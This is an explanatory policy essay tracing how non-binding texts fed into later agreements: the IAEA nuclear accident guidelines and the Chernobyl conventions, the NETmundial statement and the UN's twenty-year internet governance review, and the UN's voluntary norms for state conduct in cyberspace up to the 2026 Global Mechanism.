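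According to *A Treaty of Many Minds* (2019), a study of the declaration's drafting history, negotiators had even earlier passed over Mexico's question about how far a launching state would be responsible for changes in the people it sent to live on other celestial bodies.

The superpowers and other governments resolved the remaining disputes in private talks and announced agreement on 8 December 1966. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 19 December, again without a vote. Governments began signing it on 27 January 1967, and it took effect on 10 October.

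Governments could accept a principle in the declaration and still take years to agree on the details. The committee had almost finished a text on rescuing astronauts by late 1965, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 1967. The Assembly did not adopt a convention on liability until November 1971, eight years after governments had accepted the principle in a single sentence. Every state wants its astronauts back, but a launching state and a country under its flight path have opposite interests in how much the launcher must pay.

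### The nuclear guidelines

The nuclear guidelines had less standing than the space declaration. Specialists wrote them, as at Asilomar, and the IAEA circulated them for countries to use as they saw fit.

In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors called for a study of how countries could help one another after a nuclear accident. Experts and observers from 31 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met that summer. They recommended drafting a model text that countries could use in bilateral or regional agreements, or agree on quickly during an emergency. A second group wrote it in five days in April 1983. The IAEA published the text in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310).

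These guidelines deal with practical problems that could delay a rescue team at the border. Suppose a country with a damaged reactor asks its neighbour for helicopters and radiation specialists. The two governments have to decide who commands the team, who pays, whether the equipment is subject to import duty, and who handles the claim if a helicopter crashes into a farmhouse. Under the guidelines, the country receiving help should take overall control, repay the costs and handle the claim. But the guidelines do not require any country to give or accept help.

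The summer group of 1982 had also recommended arrangements for warning neighbouring countries. Specialists from 19 countries, again including both superpowers, worked on this in May 1984. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321), published in January 1985, list what a government should tell its neighbours when radioactive material might cross a border. They also recommend joint emergency plans, regular exercises and compatible rules on sheltering and evacuation.

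### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radiation. On 5 May G7 leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an early-warning system on 14 May.

Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, one on early notification and the other on assistance. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its members take part, adopted both at a special session from 24 to 26 September. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the notification convention took effect on 27 October. The assistance convention took effect on 26 February 1987.

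The table compares the guidelines with the texts in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and its *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | a release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | the same test, with "for another State" added |
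| Whom to tell | neighbouring states | every state that the accident may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| Details to give | facility, time and nature of the accident, the release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | nearly the same list, plus the cause and how the release is likely to develop |
| Confidentiality | keep the information confidential | recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
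| Contact points | available 24 hours a day | "available continuously" |
| Control of foreign teams | receiving state directs; the team's own leader keeps immediate control | the same |
| Costs | receiving state should repay unless both agree otherwise | helpers may offer free aid; if not, the receiving state must repay |
| Claims for damage | receiving state protects helpers from claims | the same, except for wilful misconduct, and states may opt out |

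The phrase "radiological safety significance" is distinctive enough to be good evidence of borrowing. The evidence is even better for the assistance convention, whose preamble mentions the IAEA's work on the guidelines. Both the guidelines and the convention authorise contact points to "make and receive requests for" help and to accept offers of it. Article 3 of the convention even keeps a few of the guidelines' "shoulds", where one would expect a treaty to use "shall".

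They reversed the guidelines on confidentiality, probably because Soviet secrecy had just shown the danger of keeping such information from the public. They also gave the IAEA a much larger role. Under the reporting guidelines, neighbours would warn each other directly, but the convention requires the IAEA to pass a warning on to governments and keep an up-to-date list of contacts. The larger role made sense after an accident that had spread radiation well beyond the Soviet Union's immediate neighbours.

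### What governments left out

The notification convention left out almost all the guidelines' advice on joint planning. It does not require neighbouring states to prepare emergency plans together, test them or agree on when to evacuate people. It provides only that states may consider further arrangements among themselves. The duty to warn begins with an accident, when it may be too late to work out who should evacuate whom.

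The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on the convention's list. The list does include any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which covers reactors on submarines. Article 3 says that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

Even for a civil reactor, the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the release could matter to other countries. The convention sets no radiation level for deciding this. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

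A country that receives a request for help must decide promptly whether it can assist and on what terms. It can refuse, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* page. Neither convention requires the country responsible for an accident to compensate others for the contamination.

These omissions do not show which governments objected. The opt-outs are clearer signs of resistance, since negotiators have little reason to add one if everyone accepts the clause. Under either convention, a state can reject compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Under the assistance convention, it can also opt out of the rules on claims against foreign helpers and of some of the helpers' legal immunities. Before sending its helicopters, the neighbour in the farmhouse example would need to check whether the country asking for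 help had opted out.

### Did the guidelines cause the speed?

The Chernobyl accident is by far the best explanation for governments' decision to negotiate a treaty, because calls for a worldwide convention came within three weeks of it. The existing guidelines did not cause that decision. When the reactor exploded, the assistance guidelines had been available for 27 months and the reporting guidelines for 15, and both were intended mainly for agreements between neighbouring countries.

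The guidelines do help explain how the experts finished so quickly once they started, particularly on the assistance convention. Its technical clauses on immunity, customs duties, decontamination and legal claims could easily have taken lawyers months. But many of the countries involved had already sent specialists to discuss these issues at the IAEA, and a written compromise was available. The guidelines mattered less for the notification convention, because its central duty fits into one sentence. The experts could probably have written it in a summer without them, though perhaps with a less complete list of information to share.

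The narrow subject mattered at least as much. The IAEA also had non-binding standards for the safety of nuclear plants before 1986, and Chernobyl was an obvious reason to make them compulsory. Yet governments did not adopt a binding Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. Rules on how to build and run reactors could have forced governments to spend money or close plants, whereas a duty to warn other countries requires very little until something goes wrong.

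The main powers also had reasons to agree. The Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation after two days of silence, and Western governments wanted earlier warning of the next accident. Countries with large nuclear industries could use the conventions to reassure the public without accepting new controls on their reactors. Leaving weapons out also made agreement easier. Chernobyl created or strengthened most of these interests, so their effects are hard to separate from the shock of the accident.

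The space case is stronger evidence that an earlier text can speed up a treaty, because governments had negotiated the declaration themselves and resolved real disputes in it. But the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the treaty more than two years after the declaration, because Moon landings were approaching. Their earlier agreements on nuclear tests and orbital weapons had also removed some of the most difficult issues.

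The nuclear conventions took effect quickly partly because each needed the consent of only three states, and a government could consent by signature alone, without later ratification. Three states consented this way to the notification convention on the day it opened for signature, and it became binding on them about a month later. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast, does not yet have enough ratifications to take effect.

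## NETmundial and the rules of internet governance

In April 2014, more than 1,200 people from governments, companies, technical bodies, universities and civil society met in São Paulo for NETmundial and produced a joint statement on how to run the internet. NETmundial is the fullest example of people outside government helping to draft a consensus document. The organisers published a draft, took comments from anyone and let observers watch the editing, but a committee still made important changes in the last hours. UN member states have since agreed to some of what the participants wanted, but they have kept to wording from 2005 on their own role, the issue that divided governments most.

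### The definition of 2005

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments disagreed about whether existing institutions were suitable for managing the internet. Much of the disagreement was about the United States, because ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, then worked under a contract with the US government. The governments asked the Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance to prepare for the negotiations in Tunis.

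The Working Group on Internet Governance had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part in a personal capacity and met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. They defined internet governance as governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying common principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape how people use the internet and how it evolves. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* quotes the full definition.

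Governments put this definition into the Tunis Agenda, the summit's main closing document. Governments that wanted to make the rules themselves and companies that wanted an equal say could both accept it, because the phrase "in their respective roles" does not specify what anyone's role is. Elsewhere, the Agenda describes policy authority over the internet as the sovereign right of states.

The working group offered four options for overseeing ICANN and left the choice to governments. According to an account published by Tudor Rose, the report was unanimous partly because the group was not negotiating a compromise. In Tunis, governments left American oversight in place. They also called for "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy, without agreeing on what it would involve, and asked the Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting for discussion, not negotiation.

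### Why Brazil called a meeting

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting communications on a huge scale. Its targets in Brazil included the state oil company Petrobras and President Dilma Rousseff's phone. On 24 September Rousseff told the UN General Assembly that the surveillance breached international law. She called for a "civilian multilateral framework" for the internet, a phrase that suggested an arrangement among governments.

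The plan soon changed. On 7 October ICANN and other technical organisations issued a statement that criticised mass surveillance and called for all groups, including all governments, to take part on an equal footing. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive, then visited Rousseff, and Brazil announced a meeting open to everyone. Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt (2016) give the most detailed account of how the meeting worked in *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, which they wrote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that took part.

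### From 188 contributions to a draft

The organisers collected proposals from 14 February to 8 March 2014 and received 188 from 46 countries. Civil society sent 31% of them, companies 23%, governments 15%, universities 11% and technical bodies 8%, according to *NETmundial* (Kovacs, Githaiga and Varon, 2014).

An executive committee with members from all these groups turned the proposals into a draft consisting of a list of principles and a "roadmap" for reforming institutions. The committee chose issues that many contributors had raised and kept only paragraphs that its members accepted and that seemed likely to win agreement in São Paulo, but it never published these criteria.

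A 27-member high-level committee then reviewed the text. A Brazilian minister chaired it, and the other members were 12 government representatives, 12 people from outside government and two from international organisations. Niels ten Oever of the free-expression group Article 19 said in Elektor Magazine's *Inside NETmundial* that this review had weakened the draft. An earlier version leaked by WikiLeaks referred explicitly to net neutrality and had stronger wording on mass surveillance.

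The public could comment on the draft online, paragraph by paragraph, from 15 to 21 April. NETmundial (2014) counted 1,370 comments, including 584 from civil society, 342 from the private sector and 147 from governments, though commenters reported their own affiliations and nobody checked them. The comments came from only 280 contributors, so a few groups could have written many of them. The organisers' staff summarised the suggested edits in 14 hours, which left the drafters one day to study them before the meeting.

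Some comments probably changed the text. The draft protected free expression only from "arbitrary interference". One commenter wanted to delete "arbitrary" because governments could use it to excuse censorship, and ten others agreed. The final clause instead follows Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not contain the word. Twelve commenters, ten of them from the private sector, also complained that the draft ignored creators' rights. The final version says that people's right to share information online must be "consistent with the rights of authors and creators".

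### Four microphones

NETmundial took place on 23 and 24 April, with 1,229 participants from 97 countries. In the working sessions, the organisers set up four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for technical bodies and universities, and one for governments and international organisations. The chairs called on each microphone in turn, then on someone taking part online. Each speaker had at most two minutes, with a timer on display. Ministers had to queue and keep to the same limit, whereas in most UN meetings governments speak first and for longer.

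Governments still had advantages. They supplied 38.5% of the participants, more than twice the share of any other group, and 26 of the 31 speakers at the opening ceremony. Participants spent only eight hours of the two days discussing the text.

After the working sessions, two small groups edited the principles and the roadmap in a room that observers could enter, with each change visible on a screen. The rules allowed only the session chairs and their advisers to speak, but some advisers consulted observers, and participants complained that this gave some people more influence than others. People following online had no access to these sessions.

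The high-level committee met on the last day to review the result, again in front of observers. Brown and colleagues report who asked for most of the changes it made.

### What changed before the vote of applause

The table compares earlier wording with the final statement, which NETmundial (2014) issued on the evening of 24 April. The earlier wording on surveillance, net neutrality and roles comes from the draft that NETmundial (2014) published ten days earlier. The clauses on intermediaries and on separating ICANN's work appeared after that draft.

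| Subject | Earlier wording | Final statement | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | states should conduct surveillance, including mass surveillance, in line with their human rights obligations | "collection and processing of personal data" should follow human rights law | United States |
| Net neutrality | "equal technical treatment of all protocols and data" | phrase removed; net neutrality listed for further discussion | US companies, according to Index on Censorship |
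| Online intermediaries | "essential" to protect them from liability for users' actions, within the law | limits on liability should promote economic growth, and everyone should cooperate against illegal activity | France |
| ICANN's policy and technical work | a call for structural separation | "desirable to discuss the adequate relation" between them | ICANN |
| Roles in the roadmap | "full involvement of all stakeholders" | adds "in their respective roles and responsibilities" | Brazil |

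The United States did not keep surveillance out of the final principles entirely. They contain a new clause calling for a review of surveillance laws and practices, including mass surveillance, to uphold the right to privacy. The clause closely follows a General Assembly resolution of December 2013, so governments had already accepted the wording. Although the tapping of a president's phone had prompted the meeting, participants agreed only that mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet, not that it violates human rights.

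Net neutrality means network operators treat all lawful traffic alike, so a broadband company cannot slow down a rival's video service. Index on Censorship, a campaign group, reported that American companies had pushed to postpone the issue. APC found the omission ironic, because Rousseff had enacted a Brazilian law protecting net neutrality during the meeting's opening.

An intermediary is a company that carries or hosts what other people post. Liability rules determine, for example, whether a film studio can sue a video site when someone uploads a pirated film to it. The earlier clause would have supported protecting the site to safeguard free expression. The final clause supports limits on liability but ties them to economic growth, and calls on everyone to cooperate against illegal activity. APC had little doubt that the new wording reflected the interests of the entertainment industry,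 and feared that it could lead to intermediaries having to police copyright.

Civil society also made substantial gains. The statement describes the internet as a global resource that should be managed in the public interest, and it bases internet governance on human rights. Robin Gross of the campaign group IP Justice wrote in CircleID's *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome* (2014) that civil society had been "out-lobbied" on the most contentious wording, but that it perhaps had to give up that wording to secure the broader principles.

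### Applause, then objections

The chair, Virgilio Almeida, asked the room to accept the statement by acclamation, and people stood and applauded. He gave the floor to those who disagreed only after the applause, according to the transcript in NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014).

- Russia complained that a committee chosen on unclear grounds had made the decisions and ignored all of Russia's suggestions. It would not consider implementing the principles, and asked for an organisers' report in place of the statement.
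- India's delegate had received the revised text only shortly before and had no authority to agree to it without consulting people at home. India did not want to block the document but could not associate itself with many of the recommendations, and would have preferred a chair's summary.
- Cuba objected that the statement questioned the responsibilities of states and did not recognise the role of the UN Charter. It wanted the discussions to move to the UN.
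- Ten Oever, speaking for several civil society groups, called the lack of acknowledgement of net neutrality "deeply disappointing". He also criticised the wording on surveillance and the weak legal safeguards in the clause on intermediaries.

Russia objected to the NETmundial document itself, so it would not have counted as consensus under UN rules. The organisers presented it as "rough consensus", according to Internet Policy Review's *World internet cup in Brazil* (2014). Internet engineers use that term when a chair judges that a group broadly agrees and has considered the objections, even if some people remain opposed. This prevents one participant from blocking a text, so the document could pass even though Russia, India and Cuba never accepted it.

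Russia's complaint about the process was partly fair. Brown and colleagues surveyed registered participants and found that 47% did not know who had written the first draft, while 42% thought the drafting had been transparent and 35% thought it had not. The published statement also differs from the one the audience applauded, because the organisers added a paragraph on net neutrality the next day. They explained that the high-level committee had approved the paragraph but there had been no time to insert it before the closing session.

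Other participants were satisfied. The US delegation congratulated Brazil on the meeting's success (NTIA, *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial*, 2014). Jeremy Malcolm, an expert on internet governance, granted that industry lobbyists could still dictate wording once the text moved to small groups, but pointed out that observers had been able to watch, unlike in the trade talks then under way among Pacific countries (Ermert, *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*, 2014).

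### The transfer of 2016

On 1 October 2016 the US government let its contract with ICANN expire and gave up its oversight of the internet's naming system. This is the largest reform in the NETmundial roadmap to have been carried out, but the meeting did not cause it. The government had announced its intention in March 2014, a month before the meeting in São Paulo, and the participants welcomed the announcement in their statement. They had hoped the transfer would be complete by September 2015, a year earlier than it was.

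NETmundial may have had some influence on how the transfer took place. Its participants wanted an open process that extended beyond ICANN's community. A group with members from companies, technical bodies, governments and civil society later coordinated the plan, with public comments. However, the United States had also asked for broad participation and had ruled out handing its role to an organisation led by governments, so ICANN would probably have needed a similar process anyway.

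ICANN had succeeded in weakening the separation of policy from technical work in São Paulo, but the separation later came back in a limited form. ICANN kept making policy itself and set up an affiliate, a separate legal body that it controls, to maintain the central records of names and addresses.

### The guidelines of 2024

Brazil's internet steering committee organised a second meeting, NETmundial+10, in São Paulo in April 2024. The participants wanted to influence the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact and on the twenty-year review of the World Summit. The meeting received more than 150 contributions beforehand, according to the World Economic Forum's *Navigating the future of digital governance* (2024).

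The statement from NETmundial+10 (2024) opens with the 2014 preamble, almost word for word. The organisers' draft *Outcome document* says the 2014 principles on process should be "the basis of any future evolution in digital governance", but acknowledges that nobody had yet fully implemented them.

Most of the new material is practical advice on how to run an open process. NETmundial+10's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* set out twelve steps. In the tenth, organisers submit the final result to the wider community, which should have a way to react if the result goes against its interests. The 2014 meeting had no such step, and 58% of the participants surveyed would have liked a second round of public comments on the finished text.

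### The UN review of 2025

Governments negotiated the twenty-year review among themselves in New York during the second half of 2025. Outsiders could comment on drafts, and the two diplomats in charge set up an informal sounding board for them, as Global Network Initiative's *Reflections from ICANN85* describes. But in October, a coalition of digital rights groups was still asking to observe all the preparatory meetings and to limit closed talks to the final stage (GDRC, 2025).

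The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 17 December. The table compares the 2014 statement with the text in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

| Question | NETmundial, 2014 | UN review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | interpret roles "in a flexible manner", depending on the issue | repeats the 2005 definition, with "in their respective roles" |
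| Surveillance | review laws and practices to uphold privacy | use surveillance technology only in line with "legality, necessity and proportionality" |
| Net neutrality | left for later | absent from the section on internet governance |
| Internet Governance Forum | extend its mandate beyond five-year terms and secure its funding | make it permanent, with a stable secretariat |
| Rights online | rights that people have offline "must also be protected online" | almost the same sentence |

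The section on internet governance does not mention the 2014 statement. Governments "take note of" the 2024 guidelines as a contribution to strengthening internet governance, but that neutral phrase does not oblige any government to follow them. The reference appeared in the first revision of the text, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, credited comments from outside groups for its inclusion.

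Other parts of the review resemble the NETmundial statement but may not derive from it. The sentence on rights offline and online was already agreed language at the UN in 2012, so both groups of drafters could have taken it from there. The review's paragraph on surveillance is stronger than NETmundial's and includes the principle of proportionality, which ten Oever had noted was missing from the NETmundial text in 2014, so that principle probably came from another source.

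NETmundial more plausibly influenced the Internet Governance Forum. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* records that the UN renewed the forum's mandate in 2010 and 2015 before making it permanent. The NETmundial participants had asked for longer terms and steady funding. Their support had an early practical effect when the head of Canada's domain registry announced in São Paulo that a group of funders would give the forum at least $100,000 a year. But many governments and technical bodies also wanted a permanent forum, and the NETmundial participants relied on recommendations from a UN working group.

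### Does open drafting give a text authority?

Supporters of NETmundial made large claims for it. Neelie Kroes of the European Commission said that adoption by acclamation proved that an open approach "can produce concrete outcomes" (European Commission's *Global conference delivers momentum for reform of how internet is run* (2014)). The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, went further, arguing that critics who complained about net neutrality and surveillance had missed the point because the principles on process gave people outside government rough parity with states. In its view, the world had moved beyond the World Summit's approach.

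That prediction was about half right. No government has overseen the internet's naming system since 2016. At the UN, however, governments returned to the World Summit's wording and to many of its disputes. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) notes that the talks finally narrowed to a few long-standing questions. According to CircleID's *WSIS20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape*, Iran wanted a strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation, which had been promised in 2005 but not defined, and India thought the whole text was not ambitious enough. Tech Policy Press' *Twenty years on what WSIS20 means for international digital governance* reports that the United States, Russia and Iran dissociated themselves from parts of the text.

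Reopened disputes are weak evidence against open drafting in particular, because traditional diplomacy can also leave disputes unsettled. Governments used it to negotiate the promise of enhanced cooperation among themselves, and they were still arguing about that promise twenty years later.

It is also unclear how much the openness changed the result. Researchers at DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, used software to compare the written contributions with the final statement. Governments' contributions were the closest as a group, although the closest single document came from a civil society organisation, the Center for Democracy & Technology. Similar wording does not prove influence, particularly when the drafters had a diplomat to advise them on agreed language, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that participants from outside government took control of the drafting.

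People from companies and civil society also helped write the 2005 definition of internet governance, which has lasted for two decades. Unlike the NETmundial statement, that definition was then adopted by governments at a UN summit in Tunis, so a state that wants to change it now has to explain why it accepted the wording there. Russia, India and Cuba can oppose the flexible roles in the NETmundial statement without contradicting themselves, because they refused to accept the statement at the meeting.

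Open drafting can therefore improve a text and win the support of those who took part, but governments that stayed outside the agreement will not feel bound by it because many people commented. A pause before adoption might have helped in São Paulo by giving India's delegate time to consult New Delhi, though it would probably not have changed Russia's answer.

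## The UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace

In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Governments have reaffirmed the norms in every UN report they have since agreed on the subject, and in July 2025 they created a permanent forum to continue the discussion. No government has managed to get the norms withdrawn, but those that want to improve them have made little progress. The norms have not become a treaty, and governments have not added a twelfth.

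### From fifteen experts to the General Assembly

The UN first worked on cybersecurity through Groups of Governmental Experts, small bodies of officials from selected countries that decide by consensus. In June 2013 a group from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) states this in one sentence. Under this finding, a government whose hackers shut down a neighbour's power station, for example, cannot claim that the rules on sovereignty and the use of force don't cover computers. The experts did not settle how those rules apply and recommended further study.

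Two years later a group from 20 countries wrote the eleven norms, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three of them concern attacks on essential services, attacks launched from a state's territory, and the people who respond to emergencies:

- A state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, or stop it from serving the public, in breach of international law. A military unit that broke into a city's waterworks and switched off the pumps would probably violate this norm. If it only copied the plans, it probably would not.
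- States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. Suppose one government tells another that attacks on its hospitals are coming from a particular data centre. The second government can no longer say it did not know.
- States should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, which help victims recover from attacks, or use their own teams to attack others. The teams get protection a little like that of medics in a war.

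The norms are voluntary, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring one. According to Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report*, some of the norms were American ideas, and much of the rest of the UN report reused older UN wording.

The experts were vaguer about international law. They noted states' "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the Charter, which points to self-defence without naming it. They also listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming humanitarian law, from which they come. This vagueness probably helped the experts agree in 2015, but it left the hardest questions to the next group.

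On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the report without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2015). The resolution called on all member states "to be guided" by the report (Digital Watch, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*). It did not make the norms binding, but it turned a list by 20 countries into agreed language for the whole UN.

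### The failed round of 2017

The next group had 25 members and ended in June 2017 without a report. The United States wanted the group to state plainly what the 2015 experts had only hinted at. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists three disputed additions: humanitarian law, the right to self-defence, and a right to respond to unlawful acts. The last was a veiled reference to countermeasures, steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

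Cuba's representative, Miguel Rodríguez, objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations". He rejected treating malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, because states claiming to be victims could then justify sanctions or even military action (*Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba*, 2017). Russia and China also opposed the American position, according to *Back to Square One*, an analysis from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

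A small country has some reason for this fear. If hackers route an attack on an American bank through computers in Havana, Cuba may find it hard to prove that its government was not involved. The 2015 experts had written that the apparent origin of an attack may not be enough to blame a state.

The American expert, Michele Markoff, argued that silence about the law would be more dangerous. In *Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017), she said the law limits how victims may respond as well as what attackers may do, so clear statements about it would make conflict less likely. She also accused some participants of wanting to "walk back" what earlier groups had agreed.

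The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* describes two explanations of the collapse. One is that the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text and only Cuba's last-minute refusal prevented a deal. The other is that the two sides were too far apart to reach a deal.

Because of the failure, the group lost its agreed work on how to carry out the norms, which Markoff said had been "in vain". The norms themselves remained in place because the General Assembly had already endorsed the 2015 report. A state that disliked the report would have needed a new resolution to undo the endorsement.

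### Two rival groups, one set of norms

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups to work on the same subject. Russia and its partners proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, as Cuba had requested the year before. The United States sponsored another group of experts. In 2021 both groups adopted reports by consensus that kept the existing eleven norms, though they could easily have produced competing sets.

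The 2021 experts also avoided part of the 2017 dispute. They named humanitarian law, as the Americans had wanted, but said that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The last clause addressed Cuba's objection, although Cuba was not in the group. The experts also wrote guidance on carrying out the norms but did not change the norms.

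A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Governments adopted its last text, the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), by consensus on 11 July 2025. The table traces five points across the reports.

| Subject | 2013 | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law | "applicable" and "essential to maintaining peace and stability" | same finding | same finding | same finding |
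| Voluntary norms | general recommendations | eleven norms | the same eleven | the same eleven |
| Further norms | "could be developed over time" | same words | same words | "could continue to be developed over time" |
| Humanitarian law | absent | four principles, without naming the law | named, for armed conflict only | quotes the 2021 experts |
| New binding rules | absent | absent | possible, but not agreed by all | possible, "if appropriate" |

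Each repetition made it more awkward for a government to withdraw its agreement. Russia accepted in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In July 2025 it said only that "automatic and unconditional" application was unacceptable, in a statement included in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). It did not ask other governments to delete the 2013 finding, though it can still dispute how a rule applies to a particular attack.

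The United States has also not contested the norms, though it has rejected other UN language. In 2025 the Trump administration dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the final report because they referred to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but it praised the report for laying the groundwork for more work on responsible state behaviour.

A government can reaffirm a text without agreeing with all of it. Cuba joined the consensus on the 2025 report, which quotes the 2021 sentence on humanitarian law. It then stated for the record that nobody should "force the notion" that this law applies to cyberspace. Nicaragua did much the same.

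### The permanent forum's first year

The 2025 report created the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity that is open to all member states. It replaces the temporary groups, whose mandates governments had to renegotiate every few years. The forum holds a week of plenary meetings and a week of thematic group meetings each year, and decides by consensus.

At the Global Mechanism's first session, in March 2026, delegates elected Egriselda López, who also co-chaired the UN's first AI dialogue, as chair. Russia did not oppose her, but complained that nobody had authorised the silence procedure used to clear her candidacy, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of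 the Global Mechanism* reports that Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to match the mandate more exactly.

Delegates settled these points at their first substantive meeting, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. They adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027, and López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of one group, on threats to critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the other, on training and technical help. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records that Nicaragua and Venezuela wanted member states, rather than the chair, to choose the leaders.

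Governments also argued about which outside experts could attend. Under the 2025 rules, any government can object to a company, university or campaign group that applies, without giving a public reason. Governments objected to several applicants in 2026. Some said the objections deprived the forum of expertise, while others said they kept politics out of the discussions.

The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. So far the forum has mostly decided how it will work. The final report sets no deadline for new rules and calls only for governments to "continue discussions" on norms and international law. By contrast, the experts on autonomous weapons have a mandate, agreed by governments in November 2026, to "elaborate" an instrument, though it need not be binding.

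### A step towards a treaty, or a reason not to have one

Russia, Cuba and their partners argue that voluntary norms leave legal gaps that only a treaty can fill. Russia and several other states presented an outline of a convention in 2023. The Russian delegation pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information-security association NAMIB.

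Russia also cites the UN's new convention on cybercrime as proof that existing law is not enough. The convention shows that governments can agree on binding rules in this field. But it mainly covers prosecuting criminals and sharing evidence, so we can infer little from it about whether governments would accept limits on their own military hackers.

The United States and its allies generally reply that states already have binding duties under existing law, and that the norms describe responsible conduct in practice. Markoff took this position in 2017. In 2025 Israel was the most direct, saying there was "currently no need" for a new binding instrument and that governments should first agree on how existing law applies. Switzerland wanted to carry out the present framework before adding to it. These governments may also worry that opening treaty talks would suggest few rules apply until a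 treaty takes effect.

Some governments want both discussion of existing international law and a binding instrument. Egypt, for example, regretted that the new forum has no group on international law, but said its interest in existing law did not rule out a binding instrument.

Both supporters and opponents of a binding treaty can cite the reports. Governments agreed that the norms are "voluntary, non-binding", but also that they would consider whether the law has gaps and whether to develop additional binding obligations. The disagreement is older than the norms, since Russia and China circulated their own draft code of conduct before the 2013 report. The norms have probably made it easier for Western governments to refuse a treaty, because they can point to an agreed alternative, though those governments would probably have refused anyway.

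Israel's demand that states first reach a common understanding could also delay a treaty for a very long time. According to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026), only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026.

### Do states observe the norms?

Governments appear to have broken the norm on critical infrastructure in some well-known cases. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. Russia, whose expert had accepted the norm six months before the blackout, denies involvement.

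In 2022 a cyberattack disrupted Albania's online government services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, and the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm. Iran denied responsibility. In December 2023 a cyberattack disrupted about 70% of Iran's petrol stations, and a group that Iran links to Israel claimed it.

These cases rest on accusations and claims that the accused governments have not accepted. No UN body investigates them or rules on who is responsible. The norm covers only attacks "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, so a government at war could argue that a power station supplying an army base was a lawful target.

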